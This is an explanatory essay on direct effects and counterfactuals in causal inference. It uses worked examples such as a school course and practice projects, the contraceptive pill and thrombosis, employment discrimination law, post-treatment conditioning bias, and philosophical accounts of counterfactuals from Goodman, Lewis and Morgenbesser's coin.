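# Direct effects and counterfactuals: what goes wrong when one feature is changed and the variables that depend on it are held fixed

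## Changing one variable when others depend on it

A direct effect is the part of a cause's influence on an outcome that does not run through some other variable that the cause also changes. If a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in some other way, its direct effect with respect to blood pressure is whatever it does in that other way. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, for example that this patient would have lived if she had taken the drug. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and lawyers use both ideas when they ask what difference something makes, and it is easy to compute one while meaning the other.

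The confusion comes from the sensible rule of changing one thing, holding everything else fixed, and seeing what happens. The rule works as long as the other things do not depend on the one that changes. An agronomist who spreads fertiliser on one of two wheat plots can safely require equal rain on both, because fertiliser does not affect rain. But fertiliser also feeds weeds, which compete with the wheat. If she pulls weeds on the fertilised plot until it has no more than the other, she still learns something about fertiliser, but not how much wheat a farmer would have harvested by spreading it.

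### Variables, arrows and equations

The feature, X, is the variable whose influence is in question, such as a treatment, a policy or a personal attribute. The outcome is Y. A mediator, M, is a variable that the feature affects and that affects the outcome, like the weeds above. *Causal Inference in Statistics*, an introductory textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), uses hiring as an example. An applicant's gender may influence the employer. It also has some effect on which field the applicant enters and whether they take an advanced degree, so qualifications mediate part of the effect of gender on hiring.

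A causal graph is a drawing of such relations, with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. With a single mediator there are three possible forward arrows: X → M, M → Y and X → Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built much of this framework in the 1990s, and Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Drawing an arrow allows for a direct influence of any size, including zero, whereas omitting one assumes there is no direct influence.

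A structural causal model adds quantities to a graph. It has one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and of background conditions, the other influences that the modeller has chosen not to explain. In one toy model from the textbook, a person's salary is twice their years of schooling plus three times their years in the profession, and the model does not explain schooling or experience. The textbook defines X as a direct cause of Y if X appears in the function that gives Y its value, so whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the agronomist adds a variable for leaf nitrogen to the model, part of what counted as a direct effect of fertiliser on wheat becomes a mediated one.

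The equations describe causation in one direction only. In Pearl's example, the severity of a symptom equals a constant times the severity of a disease, plus other factors. One can solve this equation for the disease, but reading the result causally would wrongly imply that suppressing the symptom cures the patient.

The direction of causation matters when we intervene on a variable, which means setting it to a value from outside without changing its causes or the other causal relations. In the model, the analyst replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Setting the disease to zero this way changes the symptom, but setting the symptom to a constant does not affect the disease, because the symptom does not appear in the disease's equation. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a comparison of the field's three main frameworks,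 lists the assumption behind this operation as autonomy, the assumption that the mechanism for one variable can change while the mechanisms for the others stay the same.

### A student and a course

Suppose a school offers an optional course before a test. X is 1 if a student takes the course and 0 if not. M is the number of practice projects the student does, and Y is the test score. The model is

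M = 2 + 3X + u

Y = 10 + 4X + 2M + X·M + v

where u and v are the student's background terms, standing for things like free time and prior knowledge. A typical student does two projects without the course and five with it. The course adds four points by itself. Each project is worth two points to a student who has not taken the course and three points to one who has, which is what the product X·M adds: the teaching makes practice more useful.

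One student did not take the course, did two projects and scored 14. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work out what the student would have scored with the course in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction: infer the background conditions from what happened. With X = 0 the first equation gives M = 2 + u, and the student did two projects, so u = 0. The second gives Y = 10 + 4 + v, and the score was 14, so v = 0.
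2. Action: strike out whatever decided enrolment and set X = 1.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream of X, with the same u and v. Now M = 2 + 3 = 5, and Y = 10 + 4 + 10 + 5 = 29.

M(x) and Y(x) are the values M and Y take when someone sets X to x. For this student, M(0) = 2, M(1) = 5, Y(0) = 14 and Y(1) = 29. The total effect of the course on this student is Y(1) − Y(0) = 15 points. This is the change in the outcome when the feature changes and all the variables that depend on it respond.

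Abduction appears unnecessary here because both background terms came out as zero. A classmate also skipped the course but did four projects and scored 17. Her u is 2 because she did two more projects than the equations predict, and her v is −1 because they predict a score of 10 + 8 = 18 with four projects. Setting X = 1 gives seven projects and a score of 10 + 4 + 14 + 7 − 1 = 34, so the course would have raised her score by 17 points. In this model, the total effect for any student is 15 + u, because the course also adds a point for each extra project the student would have done without it.

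The procedure carries a change forward to a variable's effects, never back to its causes. The textbook illustrates this with Joe, a student in an after-school programme, with every quantity measured in standard deviations from the average. Time in the programme raises homework, and both raise the exam score. Joe has 0.5 on programme time, 1 on homework and 1.5 on the exam. If he had doubled his homework, the mediator, to 2, his score would have been 1.9. His programme time stays at 0.5 because homework is an effect of the programme, and changing an effect from outside gives no reason to revise its cause.

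### What the first step does, and what it needs

Abduction makes the answer a counterfactual about one student instead of a forecast for students in general. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a borrowed example. A person can win $10,000 by calling a coin toss correctly, calls heads, and loses. For anyone about to guess, the choice of call has no effect on expected winnings. But this person's loss shows that the coin came up tails, and the counterfactual keeps that fact. Calling tails would have won, so the counterfactual effect of the call is the whole $10,000.

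Nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same student, because only one of them happens. Statisticians, following Paul Holland, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. An experiment that assigns the course at random can still estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population, which is 15 in a school where u averages zero. But it cannot show that the effect was 15 for one student and 17 for her classmate, since those figures come from the equations.

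The individual answer therefore depends on the model. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) states the first requirement, which is that the observations contain enough information for the analyst to recover the background terms. In the course example they do, because there are two unknowns and the school recorded both the projects and the score. Had it recorded only that the student skipped the course and scored 14, the data would fit two projects and v = 0, and equally three projects and v = −2. In the second case u = 1, and with the course the student would have done six projects and scored 30, a gain of 16. When the evidence fits several possibilities, the procedure assigns them probabilities, updates these on the evidence, and returns an expected value.

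The second step also relies on a convention. The analyst keeps the background conditions and breaks one of the laws, as if someone had stepped in and enrolled the student. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts this reading with one that keeps the laws intact and changes the background. On that second reading, if this student had taken the course, she would have been a keener student to begin with. People sometimes reason this way, but it answers a question about what else must have been true, and someone deciding whether the course is worth offering usually wants the first reading. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats the three steps as the definition of a counterfactual in a structural causal model. A different model, including one with a different account of how the background terms enter, can give a different answer.

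The figure of 29 is only as reliable as the equations, but given the equations it is precisely defined. Everything below treats the equations as known, to keep doubts about the data separate from the question of what to compute.

### Holding the projects at two

The first student has two projects and a score of 14. If we change only the course, from 0 to 1, and hold the number of projects at two, the score becomes 10 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20, a gain of 6.

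| | Course (X) | Projects (M) | Score (Y) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | 0 | 2 | 14 | |
| Course, projects respond | 1 | 5 | 29 | 15 |
| Course, projects held at two | 1 | 2 | 20 | 6 |

The two answers differ by nine points because taking the course leads the student to do three more projects, and each project adds three points for a student who has taken the course.

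The calculation that gives 6 replaces two of the model's equations. It sets X = 1 and M = 2, which cuts the arrow from the course to the projects. If Y(x, m) is the score when someone sets X to x and M to m, the calculation is Y(1, 2) − Y(0, 2), which the literature calls a controlled direct effect. (Two is also the number of projects this student did without the course, which is the starting point for a separate family of definitions, the natural effects.) Intervening on two variables is legitimate. For example, if the school's workshop has room for only two projects per student, then 6 is exactly what the course would add to this student's score, and a head teacher who expected 15 would be wrong.

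But the question was what would have happened if the student had taken the course. She would then have done five projects instead of two, because the course leads students to do more projects. She would score 20 only if someone enrolled her and also prevented her from doing the extra projects. The course's effect under that restriction is correctly given as 6 points, but its effect in the original question is 15 points, so 6 is too low by nine.

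This mistake is easy to make because "everything else the same" sounds like a description of the counterfactual. The three-step procedure does keep the background conditions and every equation except the one for X the same, but it lets the values of variables downstream of X change. In the course example, holding the student's circumstances fixed is different from holding her behaviour fixed, because any behaviour that depends on the course can still change.

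### The wrong quantity and the bad estimate

A researcher who reports the effect of the course may compute the wrong quantity for her question, or choose the right quantity and estimate it badly. People arguing about direct effects often confuse these mistakes, partly because both usually produce a number that doesn't match what happens when the school introduces the course.

Pearl divides every causal study into four steps: define the quantity, state the assumptions, check whether data could in principle determine the quantity under those assumptions, and only then estimate it. The definition comes before any consideration of how students end up in the course. Reporting 6 to someone who asked for the quantity that equals 15 is an error in the definition, which the later steps can't correct.

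Bad estimation is a different problem. Wang and colleagues mention a job-training programme whose participants tend to be better educated or more motivated, and would have done better in the labour market even without the training. Similarly, suppose students who enrol in the course would score three points higher than the others anyway, for reasons unrelated to the course or the projects. A researcher wants to know the total effect, which is 15 points. She compares the average scores of students who took the course and students who did not, and finds a gap of 18. The remedy is to assign the course by lottery, or to measure motivation and adjust for it.

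Neither remedy changes the 6. A researcher could assign the course by lottery, enforce a cap of two projects per student, and enrol ten thousand students. Her estimate would be close to 6, with a tiny margin of error, but it would measure the effect of the course under the cap. If the school does not plan to cap projects, it still would not know what effect to expect.

The two failures can also occur together. An analyst who wants the total effect may control for the number of projects in her regression because it predicts the score. She is then estimating some kind of direct effect without noticing, and even that estimate may be wrong, because comparing students who happened to do the same number of projects is not the same as setting that number, and can introduce bias. Adding more controls of this kind makes the analysis look more rigorous but takes it further from the total effect she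 wanted.

Pearl separates meaning from estimation in a similar way. He notes that hidden links between the background terms may make a causal coefficient impossible to estimate from ordinary data, but they do not change its definition. Suppose a researcher had the true equations, including the background terms. The gap of 18 would disappear, because it came from not knowing how enrolled students differed from the rest. The 6 and the 15 would both still be correct, and she would still have to decide which one she was asked for.

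## The case for holding the mediators fixed

A researcher who reports 6 to someone asking for 15 has made a mistake, but many people hold a mediator fixed on purpose because they want the part of the effect that remains. Germund Hesslow gave the standard example in *Philosophy of Science* in 1976. The contraceptive pill can cause thrombosis, a blood clot that blocks a vessel. It also prevents pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too, so the pill promotes thrombosis by one route and prevents it by another.

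Hesslow was arguing against a philosophical theory, associated with Patrick Suppes, that a cause makes its effect more probable. Under this theory, a pill that lowers the overall rate of thrombosis seems not to count as a cause of thrombosis, even though it gives some women clots. *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978) replied that Suppes's version of the theory avoids this problem. Pearl later used the example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) to explain why a scientist might prefer the direct effect to the total effect.

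Some invented numbers show the reason. Suppose these are the yearly cases of thrombosis per 100,000 women:

| | Not pregnant | Pregnant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pill | 10 | 110 |
| Pill | 30 | 130 |

The pill adds 20 cases of thrombosis among pregnant women and 20 among women who are not pregnant. In a town where women use no other contraception, half of them become pregnant in a year without the pill, and one in ten do with it. The rate of thrombosis is 60 without the pill (half of 10 plus half of 110) and 40 with it (nine tenths of 30 plus one tenth of 130). The total effect is therefore a fall of 20 cases, although the direct effect is a rise of 20.

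In a second town, most women have no partner or already use other contraception, so the pill lowers the pregnancy rate only from 10% to 2%. The rate of thrombosis is 20 without the pill and 32 with it, so the total effect is a rise of 12. In both towns, the total effect is 20 minus 100 times the fall in the pregnancy rate. The 20 and the 100 depend on physiology and don't differ between the towns, but the fall in the pregnancy rate depends on how people in each town live.

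Pearl argues that the direct effect is a stable biological relationship, which does not vary with marital status or anything else that affects a woman's chance of becoming pregnant. A researcher can therefore measure it in one place and use it in another. The direct effect also matters to individual patients. A woman who has been sterilised and takes the pill for some other reason faces the extra 20 cases per 100,000 and gets none of the protection, but a doctor relying on a trial from the first town would conclude that the pill lowers her risk.

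The direct effect may still differ between towns. If the pill added 20 cases among non-smokers and 60 among smokers, the direct effect would be larger in a town with more smokers. But the share of smokers would also change the total effect, which depends on the pregnancy rate as well. The direct effect therefore depends on fewer local facts than the total effect does.

### When someone really does hold the rest fixed

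American courts use a direct effect to define discrimination. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a white woman claimed that a steel company had fired her because of her race. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit described the central question in any such case as whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had remained the same". Carson lost. The company said it had fired her because she was a mediocre employee who got on badly with her colleagues, and she had too little evidence that the real reason was race.

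The judges illustrated the principle with an employer that ranks its staff each year, keeping black workers only if they rank in the top quarter and white workers only if they rank in the top half. It dismisses a black worker at the 60th percentile but would have kept a white one. Rank is the mediator, and the judges held it at the 60th percentile while changing race. The employer would keep both workers at the 80th percentile and dismiss both at the 30th, so race makes a difference only between the 50th and 75th percentiles.

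A court has good reason to frame the question this way, because the employer did not decide where its applicants went to school, and a lawsuit over a hiring decision concerns only that decision. As Pearl puts it, the parties are not disputing the effect of race on qualifications or the effect of qualifications on hiring. The same court has kept the test. In an opinion that cites a 2022 case, available on the legal website FindLaw, it asks what the employer would have done had the plaintiff's race been different. There are separate disputes about whether anyone can coherently change a person's race and nothing else, and about what to do when the rankings are themselves biased.

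In Pearl's other example, a policy fixes the mediator. A drug gives some patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which may affect the disease or alter how well the drug works. Suppose that 40% of untreated patients recover, with or without aspirin. Among patients on the drug, 45% recover without aspirin and 70% with it. Untreated patients take no aspirin, and the drug leads 60% of patients to take it, for reasons unrelated to their chances of recovery. Then 60% of treated patients recover, so the drug's total effect is a gain of 20 percentage points.

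If a hospital bans aspirin during treatment, the drug adds only 5 points. If it gives everyone aspirin, the drug adds 30. The total effect of 20 would be wrong under either rule, because it includes a pattern of aspirin use that the rule abolishes. The hospital should use the direct effect for the rule it plans to enforce. (To choose between the rules it also needs to compare 70 with 45, which is an effect of aspirin among treated patients.)

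### One effect for each level of the mediator

The controlled direct effect is the change in the outcome when the feature changes and someone sets the mediator to one stated value:

Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

In the student example, a student with m projects scores 14 + 3m + v with the course and 10 + 2m + v without it, a difference of 4 + m. So the course adds 6 points if the school sets projects at two and 9 points if it sets them at five.

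The controlled direct effect does not depend on the student's background terms, because v cancels and u, which determines how many projects she would do if left alone, never enters. The classmate from the earlier example, whose total effect was 17 instead of 15, therefore has the same controlled direct effects as the first student. These effects are portable in the same way as the pill's direct effect, since a school full of keener students has a different total effect but the same 4 + m.

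A drawback of holding the mediator M fixed is that each level of M has its own direct effect. Pearl counts X as having a controlled direct effect if it makes a difference at some level of M, so finding zero at one level does not show that there is none. In his example, a drug works for a patient only in combination with aspirin, so its controlled direct effect on her is zero without aspirin and positive with it.

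It is tempting to subtract the direct effect from the total and call the remainder the effect that runs through the mediator. If we delete the product term X·M from the student model, this works. The direct effect is then 4 at every level, the course still leads to three more projects worth two points each, and 4 + 6 gives the new total effect of 10. With the product term it fails:

| Projects set at | Controlled direct effect | Total effect (15) minus direct effect |
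| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 |

The three extra projects are worth 9 points to a student who has taken the course. At m = 0 the remainder is 11, because it also includes the extra point the course adds to each of the two projects she would have done anyway. At m = 5 the remainder is 6, because the direct effect already includes the extra point on each of the three projects she does only because of the course. So the remainder mixes the effect of doing more projects with the interaction between projects and course, in proportions that depend on the chosen level of m.

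Methodologists disagree about whether the remainder is worth reporting. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* concludes that it no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation once the feature and the mediator interact. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, call it the eliminated effect and defend reporting it, arguing that the indirect effect and the interaction are both part of the mechanism by which a cause works, so a large remainder shows that the mediator matters. The student example supports a position between these two. If the school capped projects at two, the course's effect would be nine points smaller, which is useful to know. But it would be wrong to call those nine points the share of the effect that passes through projects, because the figure would be eleven or six under another cap.

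There is no controlled indirect effect to match the controlled direct effect. Pearl points out that holding M fixed blocks the path through M, but holding variables fixed cannot block the arrow that runs straight from X to Y. If the school kept a student off the course and set her projects at five instead of two, her score would rise by 6. That is an effect of projects, and only someone who already knew that the course would have led her to do five could connect it to the course.

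### Randomising both variables

The main practical argument for the controlled direct effect is that an experiment can measure it. A lottery for the course gives the total effect. To get the controlled direct effect, the school runs a second, independent lottery that decides how many projects each student does, say two or five, and enforces the result. If the background terms average zero, the four groups have these average scores:

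| | Two projects | Five projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No course | 14 | 20 |
| Course | 20 | 29 |

Subtracting down the columns gives 6 and 9. The comparison is fair because the second lottery assigns the projects by chance, just as the first assigns the course, so students in the top and bottom cells of a column have the same mix of free time and prior knowledge. It doesn't require knowing how many projects a student would have done in other circumstances. Estimating the natural direct effect does, because that effect keeps each person's mediator at the value it would have had without the change.

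Acharya and colleagues use this plan in a survey experiment on public support for US Supreme Court nominees. Some respondents read a profile that states the nominee's race, which the researchers assign at random, and many of them will guess the nominee's party from the race. Others read a profile in which the researchers assign both race and party at random. In the first group, comparing black and white nominees gives the total effect of race, including the effect of those guesses. In the second group, the same comparison gives the controlled direct effect. Telling respondents the party reduced the effect of race, and the researchers conclude that inferred party explains most of the total effect.

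A second experiment in the same paper had the opposite result. Americans are less willing to support a preemptive strike against a democracy than against a non-democracy, and the gap grew when respondents were also told how threatening the country was. If beliefs about the threat had accounted for the whole gap, fixing them would have closed it. Instead, fixing them made the type of government matter more.

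### What counts as setting the mediator

When we write Y(x, m), we assume that a person has one definite outcome when someone sets M to m, which is doubtful for some mediators. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure partly by reducing body weight, and a researcher wants its direct effect with weight held at 70 kilograms. She could get a patient to that weight by diet, exercise, surgery or withholding water, and each would affect blood pressure differently. Until she chooses a method, "blood pressure at 70 kilograms" has no single value.

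*On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations* (2010) is Pearl's published exchange with the statisticians Thomas Richardson and James Robins about how counterfactuals get their meaning. Richardson and Robins held that all counterfactuals are vague to some degree, and that we make them precise by describing the interventions they stand for, even if nobody could carry them out. Pearl replied that counterfactuals get their meaning from scientific laws, before anyone thinks of an intervention. For example, Newton attributed the tides to the moon's attraction without considering how to move the moon. Pearl added that a law is useful because it covers many future interventions, and that whoever intervenes has to work out how the intervention fits the law.

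Under Newton's law, the moon's pull depends on its mass and distance, regardless of how it came to be at that distance. No similar law connects blood pressure to body weight, because ten kilograms of fat and ten kilograms of muscle act differently on the heart. Pearl's reply therefore defends holding fixed mediators like the moon's distance, but not weight. Researchers can address this by replacing weight with fat mass, muscle mass and fluid, or by stating how weight is held fixed, as in "weight held at 70 kilograms by diet". Either way, they have to say more about what they mean, as Robins and Richardson asked.

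The same difficulty affects the student example. A student whom the school forces to do five projects may learn less from them than one who chooses to do them. The 9 points at m = 5 would then be too high for a compulsory rule, and the model would need separate variables for voluntary and compulsory projects. Acharya and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that a respondent who guesses that a nominee is a Democrat reacts in the same way as one who has been told so. They say this could fail because stating the party may lead respondents to think that the study is about partisanship and to give party more weight. If it does fail, they say, the design cannot connect the experiment to the mechanism at work when nobody mentions party.

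Shrier (2024) makes a more practical complaint in *Recanting witness and natural direct effects*. He argues that researchers can rarely control all the causes of a mediator, especially in biology, where one process often takes over when another stops. A doctor can sometimes stop a drug from affecting a mediator but can seldom hold the mediator at one value in every patient. Shrier therefore thinks the natural direct effect is usually more relevant in the clinic. This seems right for medicine, but the controlled direct effect suits cases like the aspirin ban or the cap on projects, where someone can enforce a value.

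### Comparing people who share a value

Most researchers who claim to hold a mediator fixed measure it rather than set it. They then compare people who have the same value, either by selecting those people or by adding the mediator to a regression. Statisticians call this conditioning on the mediator. It can give a wrong answer even when the feature was randomly assigned and the sample is very large.

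The following example adapts one from Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. A school assigns pupils to a civics class by lottery, so X is 1 or 0 by chance. U is an index of family background that nobody measures. M is a pupil's interest in politics after the class, and Y is an index of how often the pupil later votes. The true equations are

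M = X + U

Y = U

The class raises interest, but neither the class nor interest affects voting. The total effect of X on Y is zero, and so is the controlled direct effect at every level of M, since setting X and M does not change U.

A researcher regresses Y on X and M to find the effect of the class with interest held constant. The first equation gives U = M − X, and substituting this into the second gives Y = M − X. The regression therefore fits the data perfectly, with a coefficient of 1 on interest and −1 on the class. These coefficients wrongly suggest that the class discourages voting and that interest encourages it.

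Suppose two pupils both have an interest of 3, but one took the class and has a background index of 2, while the other did not and has an index of 3. The second pupil votes more because of his background. Comparing pupils with equal interest pairs each one who took the class with someone from a family one step higher on the index, which undoes the balance that the lottery created. Interest is a collider, meaning a variable that two others both affect, in this case the class and family background. Conditioning on a collider makes its causes appear related even when they are independent. If the researcher had left interest (M) out, the lottery would have given her the correct answer of zero.

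Montgomery and colleagues show that in general the bias can have either sign and any size, depending on how strongly the unmeasured variable affects the outcome. To see how much it can matter, they ran an experiment in April 2017 with about 1,200 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court, and a random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, on a four-point scale. The sample leaned Democratic, and the endorsement lowered the average rating by 0.214.

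The endorsement might have worked by making Eid seem more conservative, so the team calculated how far each participant placed her from themselves on a seven-point ideological scale. Because participants placed her after reading the biography, the endorsement could affect this distance.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement |
| --- | --- |
| All participants, no control | −0.214 |
| Controlling for ideological distance | −0.057 (not statistically significant) |
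| Only participants who felt close to Eid | +0.257 |
| Only participants who felt far from Eid | −0.460 |

The positive figure does not show that the endorsement won over people who felt close to Eid. Participants who had read about Trump placed Eid almost a full point further to the right, so those who felt close to her were themselves more conservative than their counterparts in the other group (4.6 against 3.7 on the scale). The figure therefore compares conservatives who know of the endorsement with centrists who do not. The figure of −0.057 has the same flaw and may be far above or below the true direct effect.

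Even published researchers often make this error. Montgomery and colleagues examined all 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and in 35 of them (46.7%) the researchers had conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. Sixteen controlled for such a variable, eleven dropped participants on the basis of one, for example by removing people who failed an attention check, and eight did both. In nine articles, the reported results showed that the treatment had affected the variable. Some of these analyses were secondary, so not all 35 headline findings are necessarily wrong. The error is probably more common in observational studies. *Pervasive problem*, a page of lecture notes, quotes a count by Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, who found that 40% of papers in three top political science journals between 2010 and 2015 explicitly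 conditioned on such a variable and another 27% plausibly did.

### When a second lottery is impossible

Someone who wants the total effect of a randomised treatment can most simply leave the mediator out of the analysis. In observational studies, however, Rosenbaum (1984) points out in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* that an analyst can get a biased estimate with or without adjusting for a variable measured after treatment. He describes two situations in which adjusting may be advisable. In the first, the later variable stands in for an unmeasured earlier one, such as when test scores from the second year of high school are used in place of scores from before high school. In the second, the groups differ greatly on a later variable that the treatment was unlikely to have changed much.

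The civics example shows why this can be sensible. Suppose pupils choose the class themselves, those who choose it come from families d steps higher on the index, and the class raises interest by a instead of by 1. The true effect is zero, but the estimate is d if interest is left out and −a if it is included. Controlling for interest, even though the class affects it, therefore gives a smaller error when a is small and d is large. Rosenbaum's advice in both situations is to test how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the later variable (a in this example).

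Someone who wants the direct effect needs a different method, and Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, borrow one from biostatistics called sequential g-estimation. It deals with a trap that ordinary regression cannot avoid. Often some third variable affects both the mediator and the outcome, and the feature affects it too. Leaving it out biases the estimate for the mediator. But including it removes the part of the feature's direct effect that runs through that third variable. The method uses it in one step and drops it in the next:

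1. Regress the outcome on the feature, the mediator, the background variables and the third variable, and use the result to estimate the effect of the mediator alone.
2. Subtract that estimated effect from each case's outcome, which gives the outcome as it would have been with the mediator at a chosen value.
3. Regress this adjusted outcome on the feature and the background variables only. The coefficient on the feature is the controlled direct effect.

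One application concerns the claim that societies which traditionally farmed with ploughs give women less political power today. Ploughs may also have made countries richer, and higher national income may help women into office, so the two effects could cancel out. The plough's estimated total effect on the percentage of political posts held by women is about −2.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With income held at its average, the estimated effect is about −4.8 points (95% interval −9.4 to −0.2).

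The method gives the right answer only if the analyst has measured everything that affects both the mediator and the outcome. In the civics example, that includes family background. For the plough, the listed variables, which include oil wealth and years of civil conflict, would have to cover everything that influences both a country's income and its share of female politicians. That is hard to believe of any comparison between countries, and the upper end of the interval, −0.2, is already close to zero. The basic version also assumes that the mediator's effect does not depend on the third variable. Zhou and Wodtke (2018) remove this restriction with a different procedure in *A Regression-with-Residuals Method for Estimating Controlled Direct Effects*.

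Experimenters who only want to know whether an effect differs between kinds of people can instead measure the variable that divides them before the treatment, when the treatment cannot yet have changed it. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, warn that asking people about their politics before showing them a political message may change how they react to the message. Experimenters therefore have to weigh this bias against the bias from measuring after the treatment.

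## The case for letting everything downstream respond

A cap on projects or a legal test gives someone a reason to hold a mediator fixed. Philosophers have mostly asked what to do without such a reason, and their usual answer is to let the mediator change. They reached it by asking a more general question about which actual facts we may keep when we suppose something that did not happen.

Nelson Goodman set out the puzzle in "The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals" (1947), using the example of a dry match that nobody struck. If someone had struck it, it would have lit. To conclude this, we need the laws of combustion and some facts about the situation, such as that the match was dry and the room contained oxygen. But it is also a fact that the match did not light. If we keep that fact and drop the dryness, the same laws lead us to conclude that if someone had struck the match, it would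 not have been dry. Both arguments use only true facts and correct laws, but only the first gives the right answer.

Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that would still hold if the supposition were true, which he called cotenable with it. The match's dryness is cotenable with striking it, but its failure to light is not. He saw that this leads into a circle, and he found no way out of it. To decide whether the match would still have been dry, we need another counterfactual, which needs its own list of cotenable facts.

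Despite the circularity, the answer is useful. The student from the earlier example skipped the course, did two projects and scored 14. Suppose she had taken the course. If we hold her two projects fixed, her score is 20. But her score of 14 is also a fact, and holding scores fixed in this way would imply that the course makes no difference to any student's score. Nobody holds the score fixed, because it depends on the course. The number of projects also depends on the course, so we should let it change for the same reason.

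### Lewis's closest worlds

David Lewis replaced Goodman's list of facts with a comparison of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. His book *Counterfactuals* (1973) opens with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. Roughly, this is true if they topple over in the worlds that contain tailless kangaroos and otherwise resemble ours as closely as they can.

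The obvious worry is what counts as resemblance. Kit Fine pressed it with an example about Richard Nixon, who, let us assume, had a button that would reliably launch a nuclear attack and never pressed it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal dies in the wire is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied by comparing the candidates, on the assumption that the laws of nature are deterministic:

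- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, which is a tiny violation of law (Lewis calls it a miracle). He presses the button, the laws take over, and war follows.
- Nothing violates any law. Then the world must differ from ours at every earlier time as well, because the same past under the same laws would have led Nixon not to press.
- The neurons fire, and then a second small miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint is on the button and his memories are different.
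- A vast and varied miracle stops the signal and also removes every trace of what he did.

If the ordinary judgement is right, the first world must be the closest. Lewis therefore gives most weight to avoiding big, widespread violations of law, then to having as large a region as possible that matches our world perfectly, then to avoiding small violations. He gives approximate similarity little or no weight. On this ranking, the world with the dead signal is less close, because it requires a second miracle and gains only an approximate match.

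An analyst who holds the mediator fixed is describing that losing world. Pressing the button is the feature, the signal is the mediator and the launch is the outcome. There was no signal in the actual world, so if she holds the signal at "none" and changes only the button, she finds that pressing it has no effect on the launch.

Lewis acknowledges that he chose his ranking to fit judgements he already accepted, so it isn't independent evidence for them. It is more useful for showing what we have to give up if we reject those judgements.

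### Morgenbesser's coin

Lewis admitted that he did not know why approximate similarity seems to matter in some cases and not in others. One awkward case came from Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline a bet on heads, and the coin, which lands purely by chance, comes up heads. It seems right to say that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. This judgment holds the coin's result fixed, even though neither the past nor the laws guaranteed it. In a similar case from Phillips, a traveller narrowly misses a plane that then crashes because of chance events. She can reasonably say that if she had caught it, she would probably be dead.

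Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, explains why Lewis's ranking does not achieve this. In his example, a gambler called Lucky bets on heads while the coin is in the air, and it lands tails. In one world where he bets on tails instead, the coin still lands tails and he wins. In another, it lands heads and he loses. Each world matches ours in one respect, either how the coin fell or the fact that Lucky lost, and the ranking does not favor either world. Schaffer proposes counting a match only when the matching fact is causally independent of the supposition. Lucky's bet has no influence on how the coin lands, so the coin still lands tails. The bet does influence whether he wins, so his loss need not be held fixed.

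The rule also predicts when the judgement should weaken. If we suppose instead that Lucky had swatted the coin in mid-air, we say only that he might have won. Schaffer notes that people also become less sure about the original case once they consider that the sound waves from placing a bet could disturb the coin.

In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment (2006) uses one example to separate the two kinds of supposition. A man called Bugsy has two coin-tossing devices, A and B, both random and fair. He uses A, and the coin lands heads. Most people Kment asked said there was no reason to think it would still have landed heads if he had used B. Before tossing again, Bugsy offers you a bet on heads, which you decline. The coin lands heads, and most people agreed that you would have won if you had accepted. Using B would have changed how the result came about, but accepting the bet would not.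 Kment concludes that a fact shared by two worlds makes them closer only if it has the same explanation in both, or no explanation in either.

In another of Kment's cases, a random device inside a sealed box sends a signal to one of two further devices, and whichever receives it draws the winning lottery ticket. Ticket 17 wins. Among worlds where the signal goes to the other device, one where 17 still wins matches ours perfectly everywhere outside the box, which is a large gain in similarity on Lewis's ranking. Yet hardly anyone Kment asked thought that 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to the other device.

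Philosophers still disagree about the coin. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2022) argues that we can't infer counterfactual independence from causal independence, and *Morgenbesser's Coin* (2021) contains an argument for doubting the sentence about the bet altogether. Noordhof thinks we should hold fixed the facts whose probability the supposition doesn't change. Schaffer objects that Lucky's chance of losing is one half whichever way he bets, so Noordhof's proposal doesn't distinguish the loss from the fall of the coin.

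These disputes are about the facts that don't depend on the supposition. If Goodsell is right and part of the student's background is a matter of chance, we may not be justified in holding that part fixed, and 29 becomes one of several scores she might have had. But none of the objections justifies keeping her projects at two, because the course changes both how many projects she does and the probability that she does two.

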